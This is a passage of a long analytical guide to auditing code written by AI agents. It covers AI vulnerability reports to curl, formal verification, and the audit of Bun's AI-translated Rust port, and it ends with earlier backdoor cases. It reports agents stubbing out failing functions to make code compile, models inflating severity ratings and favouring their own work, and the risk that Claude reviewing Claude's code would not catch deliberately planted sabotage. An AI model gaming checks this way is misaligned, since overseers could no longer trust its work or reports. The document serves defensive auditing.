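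Maintainers have judged the findings less favorably. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos in May. After hours of work, his team concluded that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Of 34 later reports to curl that are now public, VulnCheck counts 19 that the project decided were not vulnerabilities, six that it confirmed as low severity and nine that are still pending. These 34 reports came from a scanning service that Anthropic opened to volunteers in October, which sends many reports unchecked if a project asks for that. Because curl is unusually well tested, it should have fewer serious faults left to find, and a company would probably get better results from scanning code that nobody has read.

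Someone other than the model should check its severity ratings, even when the faults it finds are real. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An auditor who passes on the model's ratings unchanged may lead engineers to make the wrong repairs first.

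Other AI companies run similar programmes but have published less about them. OpenAI launched its security agent Aardvark in late 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*, and said that it found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test codebases. That is a good result, though OpenAI chose the test. Google's Big Sleep agent found an exploitable memory fault in the database SQLite in 2024, before the fault reached an official release. In October 2025, Google said that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. That figure is small compared with Anthropic's, but it counts fixes that projects accepted, which are what an auditor's client ultimately wants.

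An audit inside one company should resemble Mozilla's experience more than curl's, because the people who receive the reports can also change the code. Anthropic says that users of Claude Security fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the service's first three weeks, which it also attributes to users being able to change the code themselves. Since August, the service has also offered scans by the newer Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), but customers get only the results, not direct access to the model.

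### Does the reviewer share the author's blind spots?

Stanford Law School's essay objected that agents that test their own code may repeat their own mistakes, and the same could be true of agents that review it. In the Wisconsin experiment, four AI audits missed that the agents' version of `less` ignored eleven of its options. An AI reviewer might miss a fault because it is too generous towards work that resembles its own, or because it doesn't know that the behavior is a fault.

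There is some evidence that models judge their own work too generously. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Most of those tasks were not code review, so the result doesn't show how many vulnerabilities a lenient reviewer would miss. It is still a good reason not to ask a model whether its own code is finished.

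The per-project results that Armillotta and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how far two models miss the same faults. Of the 35 vulnerabilities, Antaeus missed 15 when it ran on Opus 4.7 and 21 when it ran on GPT-5.4. If those misses were unrelated, the number that both models missed would be about

$$35 \times \frac{15}{35} \times \frac{21}{35} = 9$$

The two models had 13 missed faults in common. Running the second model raised the total found from 20 to 22, whereas unrelated misses would have raised it to 26. The sample is small, and some of the overlap must come from faults that are hard for any reviewer to find. But the result suggests that two models from different companies find fewer faults together than two independent reviewers would. Codex and Claude Code also both overlooked `nlmsg_new`.

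These figures come from established open-source projects, so they can't show whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code than other code. To find out, researchers would need to have several models write programs and then have each model review all of them. The objection is plausible, but the size of any such effect will be unknown until someone does this on a large codebase.

Each of the usual defences against favouritism is only partial. A separate context is nearly free and keeps the reviewer from reading the explanation given by the model that wrote the code, but the reviewer still has the same training. A different model adds some findings, as the two extra vulnerabilities show, but at Moonwell, GitHub's Copilot reviewed a change credited to Claude and missed the wrong price. A test that reproduces the fault is the strongest defence because a crash doesn't depend on anyone's opinion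 of the code, but it can't help with a fault that no model suspected.

For those, the auditor has to bring in information from outside the models. The list of memory functions raised Codex's recall by 22 percentage points, and a specification or a customer's complaint might do the same for other kinds of fault. It also makes sense for a person to read a random sample of the functions that every reviewer passed. If 200 such functions contain four serious faults, a codebase with 10,000 of them probably contains about 200, and the AI review was not enough. Finding none suggests that ordinary mistakes are rare, but the sample could easily miss a single hidden backdoor, which the section on planted backdoors covers.

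## Running the program and proving properties of it

Running the program gives an auditor firmer evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but only about the inputs someone tries. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and AI agents have recently made proofs much less work to produce. To check for anything beyond crashes with either method, someone has to state what the program should do, which may be the hardest part when nobody has read the code.

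### Fuzzing and sanitizers

To fuzz part of a program, the auditor needs a harness, a short program that passes the generated bytes to the code under test. A harness for the online shop might treat the bytes as an uploaded photo and call the function that resizes it.

Purely random bytes seldom get past the photo code's first check. A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as AFL++, which Shafique and colleagues ran on their Linux programs, can start with a few valid photos and change some of their bytes. It records which parts of the code each run reaches. If a changed photo reaches code that no earlier one did, the fuzzer keeps that photo and changes it further, so the photos gradually reach deeper into the program.

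Some checks still block it. Suppose the code accepts only files that start with a particular four bytes, and the fuzzer has no valid photo to begin with. If the code checks the bytes one at a time, each correct guess reaches a new line. The fuzzer then needs about 256 guesses per byte, or about 1,000 in total if it always changes the right byte. If the code compares all four at once, a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other, and the average number of guesses is

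$$256^4 \approx 4.3\ \text{billion}$$

At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days. Giving the fuzzer a valid sample photo avoids the problem, and some fuzzers can split the comparison into single bytes. Checksums, which programs use to detect damaged files, cause a similar problem, so testers often turn them off in the version they fuzz.

Many memory errors don't crash a program. A function that reads one byte past the end of a list usually gets whatever is stored there and continues. The auditor therefore compiles C or C++ code with sanitizers, which add checks to the program, before fuzzing it. (These are unrelated to the functions that make input safe, which are also called sanitizers.) AddressSanitizer puts a forbidden zone around each block of memory and stops the program if it reads or writes there. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose result the language leaves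 undefined, such as some additions whose total is too large to store. Python and TypeScript prevent most memory errors, so fuzzing is less productive there and mostly finds hangs and unexpected inputs that the code fails to handle.

A fuzzer tests only the code that the harness calls, and only for failures that can be detected automatically. Days of fuzzing without a crash are good evidence, but only about the code that ran, so the auditor should ask for the coverage figures along with the result. The section on planted backdoors covers fuzzing for hidden backdoors, which is harder.

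### Comparing two versions

An auditor who has a second version of the program can look for wrong answers as well as crashes. In comparison testing, the auditor gives both versions the same inputs and examines every difference in their output. The method scales well. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of a new, AI-written interpreter for part of the Python language. The new interpreter gave the same result as the standard one on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The other 850 or so were known edge cases.

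Mike Krieger of Anthropic used comparison testing when agents translated an internal tool from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a small script that ran seven real-world scenarios on both versions and listed the differences. A separate agent worked on each failing scenario until all seven passed. Seven scenarios are few for a program of that size, but Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran them four nights in a row, repairing what broke. A final check compared every command's output with the original's.

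Based on its experience with this port and Bun's, Anthropic recommends checking the tests before a port begins. Tests that depend on the old program's internal functions can't run on the new one, so the team keeps those that use the program from outside and adapts them to run on both versions. Separate agents check that the adapted tests are as strict as before. The team then runs them on the original program, where they should pass, and on deliberately broken code, where they should fail.

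An auditor can do the same with any existing test suite. For the shop, the auditor would copy the codebase, remove the check that an invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, and run the tests. If they still pass, they are not evidence that invoices are private.

Comparing the new version's outputs with the old version's treats any mistake in the old version as correct. It also produces false alarms where outputs can legitimately differ, for example because they include the time.

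Software that agents wrote from scratch usually has no older version to compare with, but the auditor can write down rules that any correct version would obey. For example, sorting the shop's products by price should not lose any of them, and a refund should never exceed the payment. Property-based testing generates inputs and checks such a rule on each one. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers the rules itself. The agent found bugs in some of the most widely used Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas, though the researchers checked the findings extensively by hand before reporting them. In a codebase nobody has read, an agent may infer a rule from code that is itself wrong, so someone who knows the business should read the list of rules.

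### How much the agents' own tests prove

Suppose the shop promises free delivery on orders over $50. An agent misreads this as "$50 or more" and writes:

```python
if total >= 50:
    delivery = 0
```

The agent also writes a test that an order of exactly $50 has free delivery. The test passes, but it repeats the agent's mistake, so it shows only that the agent was consistent. Tests that a model writes after reading finished code can be worse, because the easiest expected result to use is whatever the code returns. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites earlier research in which models often did this, and fewer than half of their expected results were right.

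Mutation testing measures how many faults a test suite would detect. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Each copy is called a mutant, and the suite detects it if at least one test fails.

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that the tests detect}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

This is more informative than line coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. As *MIST-RL* (2026) explains, running a line doesn't guarantee that a test checks its result. A test that calls the refund function and ignores the return value can cover every line of the function, but it detects only the mutants that crash or hang.

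However, the mutation score doesn't show whether the tests' expected results are right. One mutant of the delivery code replaces `>=` with `>`, which is the correct rule. The agent's test fails on this mutant, so the score goes up even though the test is wrong. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original code, so no test can detect them. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists this among its own limitations. According to research cited in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, the link between a suite's mutation score and the real faults it finds weakens sharply once the size of the suite is taken into account. The overall score is therefore less useful to an auditor than the list of undetected mutants in, for example, the payment code.

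*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent measurement of agent-written tests. The researchers gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications, but not the code, and asked for a complete test suite for each. They also prepared an average of 74 mutants per application, each of which breaks a single requirement. In a separate task, the agents wrote the applications themselves from the same specifications.

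| Model | Mutants detected | Tests that pass on the correct program | Cost per test suite | Reference tests passed by the model's own application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
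| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

The better models understood the specifications, since nearly all their tests were valid, but they tested too little. One specification required a command to accept several files. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one file, so it missed a mutant that ignored the second. Sol's suites had about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol detected 46.5% of the mutants, compared with 31.3% at its lowest, but cost about five times as much. Letting agents run the correct program made no difference to the scores, which suggests that they had trouble choosing what to test rather than working out the right answers.

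These mutants are harder to detect than most real faults. For 73% of them, exactly one test in the reference suite detects the mutant, and the median suite has 679 tests. The study doesn't compare agents with people, because a coding agent helped write the reference suites, and Egashira and colleagues kept only mutants that those suites detect. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* does compare them, and the two results are compatible if people's tests also miss a great deal. Even a thousand passing tests may leave about half of the requirements in a specification poorly protected.

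### What a proof consists of

Formal verification can rule out a fault for every input. It starts with a specification, a precise statement of a property the program should have. A proof derives that property from the code in logical steps, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step.

Suppose the shop's refund function returns the smaller of *p*, the amount the customer paid, and *r*, the amount the customer asks for. The specification is that a refund never exceeds the payment:

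$$\text{refund}(p, r) \le p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } r$$

The proof has two cases. The function returns *r* if *r* is at most *p*, and otherwise it returns *p*, so the result is never more than *p*. Those two cases cover every possible pair of numbers, which testing could not do.

The specification is still poor. A function that always returns zero satisfies it but never refunds anybody. The actual function also satisfies it when a customer enters −20, and the shop may then charge that customer $20. A better specification would also require that refunds are never negative and that the customer gets exactly *r* whenever *r* is between zero and *p*.

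AI models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. If a proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, which is nearly right, but checkers do have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in the checker Lean that made it accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An auditor who depends on an older proof can run it through a corrected checker.

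Before AI, writing proofs took too much work for most software to be formally verified. The best-known exception is seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

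Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Instead of writing new specifications, the project used 239 fuzzing harnesses that the libraries already had for Google's OSS-Fuzz service. It compiled each harness and its library, with sanitizers for the C and C++ code, into one program for RISC-V processors. Software then generated the statement that this program never crashes, Claude wrote a proof, and the Rocq proof checker verified it. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. An agent could cheat by rewriting the program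 so that it trivially could not crash, so the project penalised patches and audited them.

Each proof shows that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check. If the harness also tests a result, such as whether decompressing a compressed file restores the original, the proof covers that too. Claude found hundreds of bugs during this work, although these libraries had already been fuzzed. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

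The guarantee applies only to a program that does one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most servers use other processors, and many run several tasks at once. A company that uses one of these libraries therefore has strong evidence that the library's source code is sound, but no proof about the program its customers run. If Claude had to patch the library, the proof covers only the patched version. Claude could not prove some programs correct, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for those.

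Other researchers are working on the processor limit. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have published a proof covering a whole Linux program for x86, the processor type in most servers. Leip believes it is the first proof of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

A more serious limit is that the proof covers only the way the harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads a file in pieces. The harness asks for up to 64 bytes once and closes the file, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But suppose another program reads a 64-byte file in two requests of 40 bytes. The library should limit the second request to the 24 bytes that remain, but it compares the request with the full 64, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted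 sequence of calls, and have built them for 29 libraries. The proofs for these harnesses are much harder, and they have left them as a challenge for others.

The few weeks also aren't directly comparable to seL4's 20 person-years, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is a far stronger claim than that a program doesn't crash. A closer comparison is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two MIT researchers verified xv6, a teaching operating system whose core has 6,657 lines, in 102 days, with Claude Code writing most of the proofs. That is less than seven person-months even if both worked on nothing else. They found 11 bugs. One of their theorems states that if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. They have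 not proved that it will ever print anything, or that one program can't read another's data.

That is a very large drop in cost, even allowing for the differences, but the project still took a good deal of human work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and much of the specification, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

### Who reads the specification

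A company could ask an agent to write the code, the specification and the proof, and then advertise the result as verified. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how little that can mean. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating verified code on simple programming exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs in one set, but 94.7% of those had no statement of what the result should be. The verifier had checked other things, such as that the program finishes. The original method did not ask for such statements, so the mistake is to treat the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

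Requiring a proper specification helps but doesn't solve the problem. Vempaty and colleagues' own system ties each proof to a separate specification, yet between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark.

The description of the program can also be wrong. If an agent translates code into a mathematical language before proving anything, the proof is about the translation. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite an experiment in which Claude had to describe how etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially described the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but their advice makes a careless proof harder to sell. They recommend translating the code mechanically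 where possible, and otherwise running the translation and the original on the same inputs. The Theorem project avoids translation by proving statements about the compiled program itself.

Fuzzing is still worthwhile after a proof, because software outside the proof can fail too. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified compression program and found a memory error in the supporting software that runs every Lean program.

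A person who knows what the software is for has to read the specification. For the shop, that is whoever decides the refund policy. The auditor can put the formal statement into plain words and ask that person about particular cases, such as a valid request that gets a refund of zero. The auditor can also test whether the specification accepts answers that everyone agrees are wrong, much as Anthropic runs its tests on broken code. The auditor should also read the list of assumptions, because a proof that assumes something impossible can establish anything. An AI reviewer can help with all this but shouldn't make the final decision, since AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite.

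The specification can be very short, which makes reading it manageable. A typical proof in the Theorem project has about 600,000 lines, which nobody needs to read, while the harness behind it may fit on a page. Business rules can be even shorter. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved for a model of its software that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company now expects that agents could do more than 95% of the work. An auditor with a limited budget could choose a few such rules for the parts of the codebase that handle money and permissions, and leave the product pages to ordinary tests.

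## A worked case: the audit of Bun's million-line port

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles source files for release. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, and much of the checking that followed is public. This audit was easier than most audits of agent-written code will be, because Bun had a working older version and a very large test suite.

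Anthropic has an interest in nearly every part of the case. It bought Bun in December 2025, employs Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, and makes both the model that wrote the code and the tool that later reviewed its security. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Most of the published numbers come from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), but Bun's code and history are public, and outsiders have checked parts of both.

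### Eleven days of translation

Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of memory bugs. Zig programmers have to free memory themselves, and Bun's developers kept finding places where the program freed memory twice, never freed it, or used it after freeing it. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler normally rejects code that would use memory after it has been freed.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others, working in separate contexts, looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. When told to get everything to compile, some agents stubbed out functions that had errors, and Sumner had to change the instructions.

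Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on Linux, macOS and Windows and he had confirmed that none were being skipped. The Zig original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the work up to the merge cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

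### Who read the code

Two AI reviewers checked every line before it was committed. Sumner monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days. He reviewed the port by checking whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences and by reading "a lot of the code" beside the original Zig, though he doesn't say how much. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis that relied on AI agents, found no approving review by a person on the pull request. There is no evidence that anyone read the whole port, but Sumner read at least part of it, whereas no one read StrongDM's software.

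The team deleted its working documents from the codebase just before the merge. The merge squashed 5,512 commits into one, so the main history shows about a million lines added at once. michaellady recovered the documents, and one of them describes a thorough search for a particular fault.

For some Rust references, the compiler assumes that nothing else will change the data while the reference is in use, so it can reuse a value it read earlier instead of reading it again. Bun often violates this assumption because its functions call the user's JavaScript, which can call back into Bun and, for example, close a connection. The first function may then continue with an outdated value. Agents flagged 277 suspicious places, of which 73 survived a review. By examining the compiled machine code, the agents confirmed errors in 23. michaellady found fixes for 22 of these in the merged code, but not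 for the network function `handle_reading`.

michaellady also suspects that the tests were a "moving target", because three late commits changed them. The evidence for this is weak. Judging by their titles, one commit undid earlier changes to tests and another turned tests back on. The third adjusted tests that expect Bun to reject very deeply nested files. Sumner explains that the Rust version needs less memory for each level, so it could read a file with 25,000 levels that the old version had rejected. An auditor who finds a changed test should look for this kind of explanation before assuming that an agent cheated.

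### A complaint on the day after the merge

On 15 May, according to wiggels-dev, someone opened an issue saying that the codebase "fails even the most basic miri checks". Miri runs Rust code and reports undefined behaviour, which means operations whose results the language does not define. Compilers assume that such operations never happen, so a program that contains one may crash, give wrong answers, or work well until the next version of the compiler.

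Rust confines this risk with the keyword `unsafe`. In an unsafe block, programmers can do things the compiler can't check, such as reading from a raw memory address, and are responsible for doing them correctly. Code outside these blocks should never be able to cause undefined behaviour on its own.

In Bun it could. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example in the complaint, which creates a value called a `PathString` from a piece of text, frees the text, and then retrieves the path. Bun returns a reference to memory that has already been freed. The compiler accepts this because the unsafe step is hidden inside Bun's own function. The proposed fix marked that function as unsafe, according to abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). This makes every caller responsible for keeping the text in memory, but a caller that frees it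 too early still gets an invalid reference.

The example proves that the function was unsound, but not that Bun itself ever freed the text too early. According to Rust's documentation, code is definitely unsound if Miri finds undefined behaviour, but a clean result covers only the runs that someone tried. Sumner says Miri now checks a growing part of Bun's code automatically.

### Sorting 13,365 unsafe blocks

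A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit of every unsafe block in the port. The audit used a single search command to count 13,365 blocks, then sorted them into 15 patterns. For the largest patterns, two classifiers independently read individual blocks and answered three questions about each. An adjudicator settled every disagreement by going back to the code. The figures for the smaller patterns are estimates. Bun labels the audit as AI-generated, so the classifiers and the adjudicator were presumably AI models.

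The audit counted a block as replaceable only if safe code could no longer cause undefined behaviour in the version that users run. By that standard, about 9,300 blocks (70%) could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay, many of them where Bun calls C and C++ libraries.

The adjudicator looked only at disagreements, so it would have missed any case where both classifiers made the same mistake. If the classifiers ran on the same model, such cases could be fairly common. A person could test this by reading a random sample of the blocks where the classifiers agreed, and Bun has published the data needed for this.

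The 9,300 figure also comes from a plan, and in July Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. An unsafe block isn't necessarily faulty, and 78% of them were a single line. They are mainly useful to an auditor as a list of code to read, which the Zig version could not provide because Zig has no such keyword. The audit also listed functions that are declared safe but aren't, like the one in the complaint. Bun planned to fix those first, although doing so would not reduce the count. That seems the right order, since a function wrongly declared safe is more dangerous than code visibly marked unsafe.

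### Security reviews and fuzzing

Within about two days of the merge, the team fixed 36 security problems in the package manager, the network code and elsewhere, a number that also appears in kt3k's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). It is unclear how many the port had introduced. Repairs by agents evidently need as much checking as the original code. According to michaellady, the team dropped three automatic fixes: one would have made the program use freed memory, another had a similar problem with how long data stayed valid, and the third didn't close the hole it was meant to.

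By July, the team had completed 11 rounds of review with Anthropic's Claude Code Security and dealt with the findings. Sumner doesn't report how many faults each round found, which makes it harder to judge whether the team stopped too soon. A steady count would suggest that it did, while a count falling towards zero would suggest that the tool had little left to find.

The team also started fuzzing 14 of Bun's parsers, for formats such as JavaScript, CSS and YAML. When the fuzzer finds a failure, Claude proposes a fix and people review it. 100 billion runs had led to about 15 fixes. That is good evidence that the parsers rarely crash, but none of the four regressions that Sumner explains in detail was in these parsers.

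### Two of the 19 regressions

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. It had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently, which is an awkward kind of fault for a reviewer comparing two files line by line. In simplified form, one pair looked like this:

```text
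assert(insert(file) == expected)           Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)    Rust
```

An assertion checks a condition the programmer expects to be true. This one also called `insert`, which adds a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it. Zig runs the `insert` call in every build. Rust removes the whole line from the release builds that users get, so the file never reached the list and some pages stopped refreshing correctly. The debug builds that developers use for testing still worked.

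Static analysis could have caught this with a rule that listed every `debug_assert!` containing a function call, so that reviewers could check each one. Testing the release build could also have caught it, but only with a test that refreshed a page in the right circumstances.

Another regression concerned a list in which Bun stores long file names. The Zig version's figures fit a list with room for 8,192 names and up to 4,095 overflow blocks of 2,048 names each. An agent didn't carry over the block size. It wrote 64 as a stand-in, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, and no later phase did. The capacity fell from about 8.4 million names to

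$$8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 64 = 270{,}272$$

Some real projects have more file names than that, and Bun crashed on them. The crash itself came from an older mistake at the end of the list, which the agents had copied. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end without warning, but a project would have needed 8.4 million names for that to happen.

A text search for phrases such as "stand-in" or "until Phase B" could have found this in seconds. The agents had a formal marker for unfinished work, and michaellady found none left in the merged code. But this note was in an ordinary comment, so clearing those markers didn't expose it. An AI reviewer asked to compare every fixed number in the two versions could also have caught it, as could a test with 300,000 file names.

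### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, is the port's best-known critic. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch the bugs in a million lines of "unreviewed" Rust if they had let so many through in the Zig version. He is not a neutral observer either, since Bun was a prominent Zig project and gave Zig's foundation $60,000 a year until the relationship broke down.

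Calling the port "unreviewed" goes too far, given the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading. The question about the tests is fair but has a partial answer. In a port, the tests only have to reveal differences from the old version, and Rust's compiler prevents many of the memory bugs that the old tests had missed. But 19 differences got past more than 60,000 tests, so Kelley is right that the tests were not enough.

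AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) replies that the guide, the trial run, the hostile reviewers and the tests on several platforms amount to serious engineering. That describes the process fairly, but a careful process can still produce faulty code, and only checking the resulting code can show whether it did.

michaellady recommends comparison testing, with the old version as the reference. Bun's team did this for a later port, of a program that checks TypeScript code for errors. The new checker passed all 51,210 of the official conformance tests, but the team decided that this wasn't enough for such a complex program, according to Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*. It deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects, ran both checkers on them, and required every error to match in file, line, column and error code.

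Kelley and Sumner also disagree about whether Bun's team fuzzed the Zig version. Sumner writes that the team had fuzzed it around the clock, while Kelley says that Bun's developers told Zig's developers they weren't fuzzing anything. An auditor should ask for the fuzzing logs rather than choose which account to believe.

The cost of the port is also disputed. A forum post in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a discussion of Kelley's essay, argues that the $165,000 figure leaves out the work still needed to turn a literal translation into good Rust. The figure also excludes the unsafe audit, the security reviews and the fuzzing, because it covers only the period before the merge. No figure for the cost of the audit is public. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, views the price more favourably but adds that the port depended on extremely robust tests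 and a motivated engineer who knew the code very well. A company with a codebase that nobody has read may have neither such tests nor such an engineer.

### After the stable release

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner wrote three weeks later that "barely anyone noticed". Willison confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy of Claude Code. The database company Prisma also tested the Rust version. It had earlier found that Bun's pool of database connections stopped working after a server was paused and resumed. Its engineer Alexey Orlenko says in Sumner's account that the Rust version handled the same failures perfectly. These results are encouraging, but each program uses only part of Bun.

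The stable version came out on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), and many more people began to use the new code. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed 202 fixed issues, at least 13 of them labelled as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less could time out early, and a download could lose its last part. The release also corrected an insecure default. When Bun opened an encrypted connection, it could check the server's certificate against a name in the request's headers instead of the address it was contacting. Bun's next release fixed two regressions introduced in 1.4.1 and a fault that could close the same file twice.

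These can't all be attributed to the port, because version 1.4 also fixed more than 2,900 issues and included rewritten network code, and the release notes don't list which change caused which regression. But the 19 from July were only the regressions known at the time.

The code also changed a lot between the audit and the release. The unsafe audit describes one commit from May. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun's main bot made 15,800 commits in a single month shortly before the release, compared with 790 by Sumner. Piirainen is a frustrated user writing mainly about delays, but the numbers come from GitHub. At that pace, an audit is out of date within weeks. Bun's audit names the commit it examined and the command that produced the count, so anyone can repeat the count on the released version, but repeating the classification would take much more work.

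### Sabotage and other gaps

About a fifth of Bun's code was already in C++, and the port didn't change it. The unsafe audit doesn't cover that code, although a memory fault there can do as much harm as one in the Rust code.

A bigger gap is that none of the published checks was designed to find sabotage. Miri, the unsafe audit and the fuzzing are meant to catch accidents such as memory errors and crashes, which a backdoor need not cause. The test suite would miss any backdoor that its tests don't trigger.

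The AI reviews come closest to a check for faults introduced on purpose. The reviewers compared the new files with the old ones, so they had a fair chance of noticing added functionality that had no counterpart in the Zig version. But Claude agents wrote the code, reviewed it and carried out the later security review, so their agreement is weak evidence against a fault that Claude introduced on purpose. Nobody has published a test of these reviewers on faults planted in the port, so what share of faults they catch is unknown, even for accidental ones.

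Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone sabotaged Bun. But if the Zig version had contained a backdoor, a faithful port would have copied it, and a comparison of the two versions would have shown no difference.

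## How earlier backdoors came to light, and how earlier searches went

The published checks on Bun were meant to find accidental mistakes, so they reveal little about how to find code hidden on purpose. Older cases are more useful, although people, not AI agents, planted the code in all of them. Five well-known cases involve the compression tool XZ Utils, Juniper's firewall software ScreenOS, the programming language PHP, and the file-transfer programs vsFTPd and ProFTPD. In each, the hidden code could give someone who knew about it access to other people's computers or private data.

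| Case | Time unnoticed | What exposed it | Part played by an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | Slow logins and memory errors | None |
| Juniper ScreenOS, 2015 | About three years | Internal code review | Found the code |
| PHP, 2021 | Hours | Developers reading new commits | None beyond routine review |
| vsFTPd, 2011 | A few days | A warning to the author | None |
| ProFTPD, 2010 | A few days | Manual inspection and chance | None |

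### Luck, routine and one code review

The XZ backdoor came to light because it made computers slower. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, writes that remote logins on a development version of the Debian operating system used a lot of processing power and that a memory-checking tool gave errors. He measured a delay of about half a second and traced it to XZ. The first affected release had come out in late February, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), and Freund posted his warning on 29 March.

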